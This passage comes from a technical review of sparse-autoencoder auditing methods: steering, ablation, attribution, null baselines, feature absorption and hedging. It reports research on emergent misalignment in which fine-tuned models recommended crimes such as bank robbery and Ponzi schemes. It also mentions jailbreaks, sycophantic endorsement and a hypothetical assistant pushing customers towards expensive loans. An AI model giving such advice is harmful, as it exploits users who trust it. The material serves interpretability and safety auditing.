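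Testing an intervention on unrelated tasks shows whether its effect is specific. If removing feature C also stops the bank's assistant from calculating interest, the drop in risky advice may result from general damage to the model.

Testing several steering strengths also helps, because a steady change is better evidence than one large effect at one strength. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered with a feature named for humans creating art, the share of answers with philosophical words rose from 0% at −1,000 to 10% at −500, 50% without steering and 99% at +500. With a feature for metaphysical questions, the share fell to 1.4% at +1,000, but 89% of those answers were loops or nonsense, so the fall doesn't show how the feature affects talk of metaphysics.

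Automatic checks can miss this kind of breakdown. Common ones look for very short answers, or for the same word or character repeated many times in a row. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found settings in which these checks flagged nothing, although word variety had dropped to about a third of normal because the model was repeating whole phrases. They recommend measuring word variety directly and comparing it with that of unsteered answers to the same prompts.

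### Persona features in emergent misalignment

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) applied several of these tests to the results of an SAE search. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that follows narrow training. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in a single field, such as car maintenance. When a user asked the model trained on wrong car-maintenance answers for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

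They used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the base version of GPT-4o, and narrowed the features down in three steps:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these, at 0.4 times the typical size of an activation, and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers.
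3. They tried 15 strengths for each of the 40, used the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept the 10 features with the strongest effect.

Subtracting these features also reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The strongest, number 10, is active on quotes from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Six of the others relate to sarcasm or satire. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, while a sarcasm feature did increase falsehoods. Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character in pre-training, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. In support of this, steering the original model with the toxic persona feature made it better at predicting every bad-advice dataset.

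The feature also worked as a detector. The rise in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main experiments, but this was only partly a test on new data because some of those models had also been used for the original ranking. A separate test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. A jailbreak that asked the model to play a character had a 96% chance of activating the feature more than a harmless prompt did, and a 93% chance of activating it more than another kind of jailbreak did.

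When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, the feature's activity rose substantially with as little as 5% bad data, but misaligned answers appeared only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature could therefore serve as an early warning, but the model trained on 5% bad data scored 0% for misalignment, so a warning about that model might be a false alarm. The feature can also miss misalignment. Some models fine-tuned on human-written data gave misaligned answers with little activity in the feature, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a different problem, linked to incoherence.

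The evidence that these features are necessary for misalignment is weaker than the evidence that they can produce it. Subtracting a fixed amount is a more drastic intervention than ablation. If a feature contributes 3 and the researcher subtracts 10, the model ends up at −7 along that direction, a state it might never reach on its own. The same 44 prompts also served to choose the features and to measure their effects, which tends to exaggerate the effects.

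Wang and colleagues describe their study as a relatively easy audit, because they already knew the behaviour and could elicit it. They therefore repeated the first step using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th and the three main sarcasm features ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd, so an auditor reading the top 100 would have seen all four. Two of the final ten features weren't in the top 1,000. The later steps still required a known behaviour to measure while steering the model.

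*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and steering the other way brought misaligned models close to their original rates of misalignment. Fine-tuning had also weakened features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* likewise links features that became less active to aligned behaviour. An auditor who ranks features only by how much their activation increased would overlook these weakened features.

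### Blocking the features during training

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested more directly whether emergent misalignment depends on a few features. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on bad financial advice, which raised misaligned answers to unrelated prompts from 0% to 40%. They then selected 20 features that could induce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned one. Finally, they repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty. For a feature whose activity had risen with misalignment, the penalty on each token is:

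max(0, strength in the new model − strength in the original model)²

If a feature's activity had fallen, the two strengths are swapped. The penalty is zero unless training moves a feature in the harmful direction.

A moderate penalty reduced misalignment to 21%, and a very strong one reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu also froze the layers after the penalised one, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with almost no loss of coherence. The model still learned to give bad financial advice, so the penalty had not simply prevented learning. Penalising random features, or the features whose activity had changed most, had only part of the effect or none. All these results were measured on prompts that had not been used to select the features.

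With longer training, however, misalignment gradually returned, even with the later layers frozen, so those layers were not compensating. Replacing the penalised layer's activations with the original model's while the model wrote its answer removed the misalignment again. The relevant information was therefore passing through that layer, but outside the 20 blocked features. A new search found other features there that could steer misalignment, and blocking both sets kept it lower. Training used the 20 features first, but the model could learn to use others. If the bank blocks feature C and then keeps training its assistant, it needs to repeat the audit.

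### Latent attribution

Steering with all 2 million features in a large dictionary would take too long, so Wang and colleagues tried only those whose activity rose most. A feature can rise a lot without affecting the behaviour, and one that matters may rise only a little. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead estimate every feature's effect on the output and steer with the highest scorers. For one token of the prompt, the estimate is:

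δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

In this formula, a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and d is the feature's direction. The gradient g measures how fast the loss on a particular answer changes as the activation changes. A higher loss means the answer is less likely. δ approximates how much the loss would rise if the activation's component along d were set to its average, so a large positive δ means the feature makes the answer more likely.

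Suppose feature X's activation is 8 above its average and each unit lowers the loss by 0.001, while feature Y's activation is 2 above its average and each unit lowers the loss by 0.05. Then δ is 0.008 for X and 0.1 for Y, so Y ranks first by attribution even though X ranks first by activation.

To focus on one behaviour, the researchers take two answers to the same prompt, one with the behaviour and one without, and subtract the second answer's δ from the first's. The prompt's activations are identical, so only the gradients differ. A feature that affects the likelihood of both answers equally scores zero, however active it is. This helps with the problem of topic, because a cryptocurrency feature would score highly only if it raised the likelihood of the risky answer more than that of the prudent one.

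Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared the top 100 features by attribution with the top 100 by activation difference from a separate, aligned model. They did this for a model with emergent misalignment, using 35 pairs of answers, and for a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't, using 148 pairs. In both cases, more of the attribution features could steer the model towards or away from the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. The control was the typical effect of random features.

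One feature ranked highest by attribution in both cases. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than steering with any other feature in either list. GPT-5 described the texts that activate it as long political arguments, but the steered answers as provocative and aggressive. An auditor who read only a name based on the activating texts would probably have dismissed the feature. Earlier studies reviewed by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that this mismatch is common, and that features with a clear pattern in their inputs seldom have an equally clear effect on outputs.

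Attribution can also mislead, because it assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant as the feature's contribution is removed. In the earlier example with two features contributing 3 each and a threshold of 2, a small change to either has no effect, so both score zero even though together they cause the advice. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also measure how far the whole activation extends along d, without checking whether the SAE feature is active. An inactive feature can therefore get a score that comes from another feature with a similar direction. The ranking is best used to choose which features to test with steering and ablation.

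The method needs only one model to produce the ranking, so the bank could use it without access to the assistant's original version. But someone must already know the behaviour to supply answers with and without it.

### Attempts to prove a name wrong

A feature can pass a steering test at one strength and still have a misleading name. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen examined the Qwen feature for AI disclaimers, such as "I don't have feelings", by steering it on questions about the model's identity:

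| Steering strength | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% |
| −500 | 72.9% |
| 0 | 87.5% |
| +500 | 34.4% |
| +1,000 | 0% |

Weakening the feature and strengthening it both remove disclaimers, so a test at −1,000 alone isn't enough to show that the feature causes them. At +500, the model also starts describing itself as deep in contemplation. However, only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering, so damage from steering may explain much of the fall in disclaimers there.

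Subtracting a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave cleaner text. It reduced disclaimers from 97% to 61% of answers and raised the share in which the model called itself "we" from 6% to 100%. Most answers must therefore have contained both a disclaimer and "we", although Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the change as one voice replacing the other. The fall in disclaimers is expected from the feature's name, but the rise in "we" is not, which suggests that the name is incomplete. A check of all 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other coherent case.

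The supposed reasoning features studied by Ma and colleagues did worse. The researchers took 248 features that had passed the earlier test of inserting a few words, and had Gemini 3 Pro guess what each one detects and write two kinds of counterexample. Texts without reasoning, meant to activate the feature, counted if they reached half of its maximum activation on the original reasoning texts. Paraphrases of reasoning, meant not to activate it, counted if they stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each kind.

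None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given". The texts that activate a feature without containing any reasoning are strong evidence against calling it a reasoning feature. The paraphrases that fail to activate it are weaker evidence, because Tian and colleagues found that even well-named features can be inactive on new passages of the right kind. A determined search might also find counterexamples to almost any name. Running features with well-established meanings through the same ten rounds would show how much of the result is specific to reasoning.

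These tests show what activates a feature, but a feature that responds to "Let's break down" could still help the model reason. In a small test, Ma and colleagues steered the model with three features, each at twice its maximum strength. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the two lowest scores suggest that steering stopped the model from giving valid answers, and they are weak evidence about its reasoning. Ablating the features would better test whether the model needs them. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features, and accept that reasoning may be spread across many features or represented in a form that no single direction captures.

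## Do the standard tests show that learned features are real?

The bank's auditor has been testing features one at a time, assuming that the SAE's dictionary contains directions the assistant uses. SAE developers usually support that assumption with scores for the whole dictionary, such as explained variance, average naming scores and performance on standard tasks. Such a score is evidence only if a dictionary that could not have learned the model's features would score worse. A null test checks this by scoring such a dictionary.

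Suppose 80% of real features and 70% of meaningless ones get a naming score above 0.85. An auditor who thought a feature was 50% likely to be real should raise that to only 53% after seeing such a score (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7)). If no meaningless feature scored that high, the same score would prove the feature was real.

### Strong reconstruction, missing features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues began with synthetic data, where they could compare what an SAE had learned with the true features. They drew 3,200 true features as random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. The SAEs also had 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, so their size and sparsity matched the data. They measured recovery by the cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest direction in the SAE's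 dictionary.

In one version of the data, every true feature was active on 1 sample in 160. In the other, frequencies ranged from 1 sample in 16 to 1 in about 316,000, which is closer to the long tail of rare features in real models. The four designs included Matryoshka, in which the first part of the dictionary must also reconstruct activations on its own.

| Design | True features recovered, equal frequencies | True features recovered, realistic frequencies |
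|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three unsuccessful designs still explained about 67% of the variance, although BatchTopK had found close matches for only 3 of the 3,200 features. With realistic frequencies, all four designs explained about 71%, so explained variance did not show that TopK had recovered about five times as many features as the others.

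Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit of exactly 20 features per sample, which leaves less room for alternative descriptions than BatchTopK's average of 20. The equal-frequency data also suits TopK unusually well, because the true number of active features is close to 20 on nearly every sample (the standard deviation is about 4.5) and no feature is too rare to learn. This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it separately.

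When some features occur more often than others, the SAEs recover mostly the common ones. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences in these data, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. An SAE that minimises average error therefore gains almost nothing by learning the other 57%, although an auditor may need one of those rare features.

TopK separated 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions when frequencies were equal, so the task is possible. TopK again came closest to the true directions on a separate benchmark with correlated and nested features, which addresses the objection that real features are not independent of one another. Its average similarity to the true directions was 0.64 at 20 active features, against 0.31–0.44 for the other designs.

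### Dictionaries with random parts

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with one part held at or near random values, and compared them with fully trained ones. They used three baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change. Its encoder learns when to use each one.
- The frozen encoder has random weights, so chance decides what triggers each feature. Training can only adjust the thresholds and the directions.
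- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions that can turn during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting position, which means turning by no more than 37 degrees. Its encoder learns freely.

They then ran the usual tests. The probing test picks the single feature that best separates texts with a labelled concept, such as a profession, from texts without it, and measures how accurately a classifier can detect the concept from that feature alone. Guessing scores 0.50. The causal editing test replaces feature strengths on one word with those from another. For example, swapping values from "Tokyo" into "Paris" should change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leave its answer for the language Parisians speak as French. A mask trained for the task selects which features to swap. The score averages success at changing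 the intended fact and success at preserving the others.

For BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, halfway through Gemma-2-2B, the averages over three runs were:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
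| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In a single run of the naming test, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.87.

According to the paper's summary, its baselines match trained SAEs on naming (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). These scores come from the best baseline for each test, which is the soft-frozen decoder for naming and editing and the frozen decoder for probing. No single baseline came close on every test. The soft-frozen SAE falls well behind when the probe can use five features.

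"Match" also overstates the result. Across both models, trained SAEs scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. With only three runs of each SAE, the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons is weak evidence of a tie.

The probing result is still damaging. An SAE with random directions closes most of the gap between guessing and the trained SAE's score. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will line up with almost any concept by chance. An auditor who ranks a whole dictionary against one behaviour has the same problem.

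Some of the editing results are less informative than they look. An edit that does nothing preserves every other fact but fails to change the target fact, so it should score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is close to that, although the paper calls its performance surprisingly good. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51–0.53 and the baselines 0.48–0.52, which shows only that hardly any of the SAEs could edit facts.

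The pattern was similar for TopK SAEs on Gemma, where frozen versions stayed competitive. Korznikov and colleagues conclude from this that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artefact of the simple setting. But they also argue that these scores can't reveal whether an SAE has recovered the true features, and if that is right, the scores aren't evidence that TopK failed to recover them on Gemma.

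### How random is a soft-frozen dictionary?

The closest matches in naming and editing both depend on the soft-frozen decoder, so it matters whether that decoder is really a null. Korznikov and colleagues argue that it is, because in 2,304 dimensions the chance that a randomly placed true feature lies within reach of any of the 73,728 starting directions is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. They conclude that the dictionary can't contain the true features and that its good scores must have some other source.

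However, a direction can be useful without being exact. Suppose a feature starts at (1, 0) and the true feature is at (0, 1). The limit of 0.8 lets the learned feature turn as far as (0.8, 0.6), where its cosine similarity with the true feature is 0.6. This is too low to count as a match, but it is about 30 times the typical similarity between two random directions in so many dimensions, which is about 0.02.

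Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. The second column below applies the same geometry to each limit, and the bottom row is the frozen decoder with the same kind of random start:

| Minimum similarity to the starting direction | Closest approach to a perpendicular true feature | Probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
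| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

They emphasise that the scores barely drop between 0.80 and 0.95. But when the directions can't move at all, the editing score falls most of the way to 0.5, which suggests that much of that score comes from the small learned part of each direction. Probing scores show no such trend, so the case against them doesn't depend on the soft-frozen decoder.

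The naming result is a weak null test for a different reason. A name describes when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and the soft-frozen SAE's encoder is free to learn. One of its features could respond reliably to deadlines even if its direction were 53 degrees away from the one the model uses. The name "deadlines" would then be correct and deserve a high score. The frozen encoder is a fairer null for names because what each feature responds to is random. It did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

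Korznikov and colleagues reply to the objection that the soft-frozen decoder learns too much. They found that an ordinary SAE's directions also hardly move early in training. After 5% of training, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions were still close to their random starting positions. If the directions stayed that close until the end of training, an ordinary SAE would be little better than a soft-frozen one, and both would consist mostly of adjusted random directions. Comparing SAEs trained from different random starts could test this, because adjusted random directions should differ from run to run.

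### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the features of the two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity. They called a feature shared if it had the same partner when matched by encoder and by decoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

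Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, each with about 33,000 features, shared 42% of their features. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. SAEs with more features agreed less, and longer training increased agreement, so some of the disagreement may come from stopping training too early.

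Many of the unshared features had convincing names. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a detection score of 0.87. The most similar feature in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to fragments of words. An auditor using the second SAE could not have found the country-name feature.

Agreement between runs also depends on the SAE's design. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 found that runs shared more than 90% of their features. Higher agreement doesn't show that ReLU SAEs are more accurate, because two runs can make the same mistake. If "sidewalktree" is the most compact way to describe the data, every seed may learn it.

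*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports more favourable results. It trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and found that a feature of one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others on average. Most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. The unstable features also mattered less to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Removing them did much less harm than removing stable ones, even though four times as many were removed to make up for their being active less often.

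Even the unstable features carried some information, since different runs often covered the same region of activation space with different directions. Suppose one SAE covers a three-dimensional region with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another covers it with (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). No pair has a cosine similarity above 0.67, so under the 0.7 rule the two SAEs share no features, yet each set can describe every activation the other can. An auditor might reasonably trust that the model represents something in such a region, but not the particular way one SAE divides it up.

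These results count against the idea that trained dictionaries are mostly adjusted random directions. Suppose two SAEs start with perpendicular directions and both turn them towards the same true feature as far as the soft-frozen limit allows. Each direction then has a similarity of 0.6 with the true feature, but their similarity to each other is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, far below the 0.7 needed to count as shared. The many features that recur must usually have moved further and settled on a direction that doesn't depend on the seed. *Sanity Checks* studied different models and SAEs, so these results don't directly refute the claim about Gemma. Auditors can still use comparison across seeds as a test, because SAEs with frozen random directions would share almost no features.

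### Nameable features in a model that has learned nothing

If SAEs trained with different seeds learn the same feature, it reflects something in the activations, but that could come from the text rather than from anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested for this by replacing the weights of Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers and training ordinary SAEs on the resulting activations.

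In the largest model, features from the random versions got about the same naming scores as features from the trained one, but in the smallest models they scored lower. As a control, Heap and colleagues also fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, so that the same word had a different vector each time it appeared. Naming scores then fell almost to chance.

The control suggests an explanation. Even a random model turns each word into the same vector every time, and its layers can preserve that regularity. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, a layer that multiplies it by a random matrix W produces

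Wx = (WD)z

The layer changes the directions but not the strengths z, so an SAE could find the same features after the layer as before it. Real layers also include non-linear steps, but in small experiments by Heap and colleagues, the sparse structure remained after those steps too and sometimes became clearer.

Other researchers soon argued that the result is better evidence about naming scores than about SAEs. In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter pointed out that features active on a single token are the easiest to name, because a judge only has to look for that token. Anthropic researchers had also trained an SAE on a random one-layer model in 2023 and found features for words such as "span" and "file", but they could not make sense of most of the others.

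Heap and colleagues' own data support this reply. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over eight has 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as expected if features there respond to ideas that can be worded in many ways, but stayed low in the random models. High entropy doesn't prove that a feature is meaningful, though, because features from the control with random inputs also had high entropy.

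A feature named "file" in a model with random weights does respond to "file", so the name is accurate and its score is justified. But the score isn't evidence that the model has learned a concept. If the bank's auditor finds a feature named "quick gains", they need to know whether it responds only to the word "quick" or also to a customer who wants to double their savings by Friday.

### Certifying a dictionary and trusting a feature

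Some of these near-ties may reflect imprecise tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran a standard set of tests five times on the same SAE, varying only the random choices in the tests. For a difference between two single runs to be reliable, it had to exceed 0.035 for one-feature probing and 0.016 for naming.

Two other tests had a more basic fault. Both remove selected features and measure whether this damages the intended concept or association in a separate classifier. With 500 features removed, scores on both tests fell as training went on, so the tests favoured SAEs that had learned less. The most reliable test that Chanin examined was a version of the probing test with 113 datasets instead of five, but even this version was poor at distinguishing similar SAEs.

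Trained features clearly beat random ones on some tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE features to match corresponding items in areas such as formal mathematics and code. As a null, it replaced the trained encoder with a random one that had the same number of features and sparsity. The trained SAE did significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. The researchers had set the threshold for success at 12 of 16 in advance. This null is easier to beat than those of Korznikov and colleagues, in which the rest of the SAE can adapt to its random parts. Still, the result shows that learned features can carry information that size and sparsity alone do not provide.

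Korznikov and colleagues rightly describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs. Their results show that good scores don't guarantee a good dictionary, but they don't show that every feature in it is meaningless. In their synthetic data, even an SAE that recovered only 8% of the true features had found about 250 of them. An auditor who found one of those would be right about it, even if the rest of the dictionary was poor. But a high average naming score wouldn't show which features were real, so the evidence has to come from tests of the feature itself.

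Steering and ablation provide some of that evidence, but the editing results limit what an auditor can conclude from them. The soft-frozen SAE edited facts as well as the trained one, though its directions were probably only roughly right. In the invented audit, steering with feature C raised risky advice far more than steering with random directions did. This is good evidence that C's direction affects the advice, but much weaker evidence that C is a unit the assistant itself uses, because a direction that only partly overlaps with the true one could have the same effect. The bank can still use C to reduce risky advice, but it should be more careful about claiming to know how the assistant represents customers.

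The auditor could also run a null test on the audit by repeating the whole search with a frozen-encoder SAE on the same conversations. If that search also produces a well-named feature that changes the advice as much as C does, finding C is little evidence of the dictionary's quality. The test takes modest compute for a small model, since each SAE in *Sanity Checks* took about 12 hours to train on a single GPU. To check whether C recurs, the auditor would also need to train at least one more ordinary SAE from a different seed.

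## What can a dictionary miss, and what does a clean result mean?

Suppose the bank's auditor runs the same search on a second assistant, which answers mortgage questions, and finds no suspicious feature. The assistant may be harmless, or it may push customers in financial trouble towards expensive loans in a way the search missed. The value of the clean result depends on how likely such a miss is.

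### Concepts that are rare in the training text

An SAE can't learn a concept that never occurs in its training text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites a case in which SAEs trained on general pre-training text had no features for refusal, while SAEs trained on chats did. It also cites Anthropic's finding that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them.

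SAEs can miss rare concepts because these concepts contribute little to the average error that training reduces. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained SAEs on 500 million tokens, a typical amount for small models. A concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens would appear about 50 times. One that occurs once in 1,000 tokens would appear 500,000 times, so at equal strength it would count 10,000 times as much towards the average error. With batches of 2,048 tokens, only about one training step in 4,900 would include the rare concept. Many training methods also repurpose features that have been inactive for a set number of steps, so a feature that had begun to respond to the rare concept could be repurposed before the concept appeared again.

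SAEs learn rare concepts more slowly than common ones. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) calculates that if the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to 1/i, the rarest of 16,384 concepts takes at least 16,384 times as long to learn as the most common. The paper proposes a training rule that cancels this factor. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), SAEs trained on 56,300 pictures of fish recovered common body parts much better than rare ones.

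One remedy is to train the SAE on text about the subject of the audit. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs for two Gemma-2 models on 49 million tokens of medical questions and answers, and compared them with Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public SAEs for the same models. The medical SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variance. Their features included one for infectious mononucleosis, while the Gemma Scope features active on medical text included one for the word "often" and one for "a" and "an". These are selected examples, and the gain applies to medical text. If a concept occurs once in 10 million tokens of web text but once in 10,000 tokens of mortgage chats, it would appear about five times in 49 million tokens of web text and 4,900 times in the same amount of mortgage chats. But an SAE trained only on mortgage chats would be poor at finding a trigger unrelated to mortgages.

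### Absorption

An SAE can also learn a concept and still have a feature for it that is inactive in some of the cases where it should be active. Suppose the mortgage assistant represents "customer in financial trouble" along the direction (1, 0) and "customer has lost their job" along (0, 1). Customers who have lost their jobs are always in trouble in these conversations, so their activation is (1, 1). Other customers in trouble have the activation (1, 0). Two different dictionaries reconstruct both activations exactly:

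| Dictionary | Active features on (1, 0) | Active features on (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble (1, 0), job loss (0, 1) | Trouble at 1 | Trouble at 1, job loss at 1 |
| Trouble (1, 0), job loss (0.71, 0.71) | Trouble at 1 | Job loss at 1.41 |

For customers who have lost their jobs, the first dictionary needs two active features and has an L1 penalty of 2λ, while the second needs only one and has a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the second dictionary, whose "trouble" feature is active for customers with debts or a divorce but not for those who have lost their jobs.

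Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this problem absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They proved that absorption lowers the SAE's loss when one concept occurs only together with another. In a small simulation, an SAE recovered all four concepts when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when the researchers made one concept depend on another.

They then looked for it in Gemma-2-2B, using the first letters of words. Feature 6510 in one SAE seemed to respond to tokens that start with S, but on "short" it was inactive and a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" component as feature 6510's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.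 When they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature before ablating it, the effect disappeared. The model was still using the first-letter information on "short", but someone monitoring only feature 6510 would have missed it.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. They counted absorption only when the main feature was completely inactive and a single other feature dominated, so their rates are probably too low. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of SAE tests, adds a measure of partial absorption. *C²R* (2026) reports a training method that lowers absorption without harming reconstruction, including on an 8-billion-parameter model.

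Chanin and colleagues needed a linear probe trained on labelled letters to find these gaps. The probe showed where feature 6510 should have been active. An auditor without labels can't train such a probe. If the mortgage assistant gives bad advice to everyone in trouble, ablating the "trouble" feature would leave the advice unchanged for customers who have lost their jobs, and the auditor might conclude that the feature matters little. The auditor can partly address this by collecting the conversations in which the behaviour survives ablation and ranking features again on those alone.

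### Hedging

Absorption happens when the dictionary has a feature for each concept. If it has room for only one of two related concepts, the SAE tends to blend them, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging.

In one of the paper's examples, concept A occurs alone in 30% of samples and together with concept B in another 10%, and B never occurs alone. Both concepts have strength 1, their directions are perpendicular, and the SAE has only one feature. If the feature points exactly along A, it misses B every time, and the average squared error is 0.10. If it points about 17 degrees towards B, the error falls to 0.07, so training produces a feature that mixes A and B. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the feature is active equally often in both cases. When two concepts tend not to occur together and only one has a feature, that feature acquires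 a negative component of the other concept.

Researchers measured hedging in real SAEs by adding 64 features to a trained SAE, continuing training, and checking how far the old features' directions moved along the new ones. Without hedging, the old features should have moved little. As controls, the researchers measured movement along random directions and trained a copy without the extra features for the same time. Hedging was worst in dictionaries with 4,096 features or fewer, but still present at 65,536, the largest size tested. In one case, a new feature responded to links to style sheets in web pages, and the old feature that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links.

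An auditor can't avoid both problems by choosing the right dictionary size, because larger dictionaries have more absorption and smaller ones have more hedging. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but the first part of their dictionary has to work as a small SAE, so that part has more hedging. Giving the smaller parts less weight in training improved several test scores, though Chanin and colleagues don't expect it to remove either problem. Hedging is harder for an auditor to notice, because a hedged concept may only slightly change the direction of a feature with a different name, while an absorbed concept is included in another feature's direction at full strength.

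### Choosing L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, although researchers often treat it as a free choice between sparsity and reconstruction. They argue that setting it too low makes the dictionary mix correlated concepts, even when it has enough latents to represent each one separately.

In one experiment, SAEs with 50 features were trained on synthetic activations built from 50 true features, an average of 11 of which were active at a time. With an L0 (the average number of features the SAE uses per input) of 11, the SAE recovered every true feature. With an L0 of 18, some features were mixtures, but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every feature was a mixture. A dictionary of the true features, limited to using 5 at a time, had a squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE trained at that L0, so an auditor choosing between them by reconstruction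 error would have rejected the correct dictionary.

Which concepts a feature mixes depends on how they correlate in the data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a feature for French poetry could contain a negative component of Harry Potter, because the two rarely occur together. Steering with such a feature changes several concepts at once, possibly in combinations the model has never processed. Starting training with a high L0 and lowering it to the correct value still produced the correct features, but starting with an L0 that was too low left permanent errors.

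In a real model, nobody knows the correct L0. Their proposed diagnostic uses the fact that mixtures of the same concepts point in similar directions:

c = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of features

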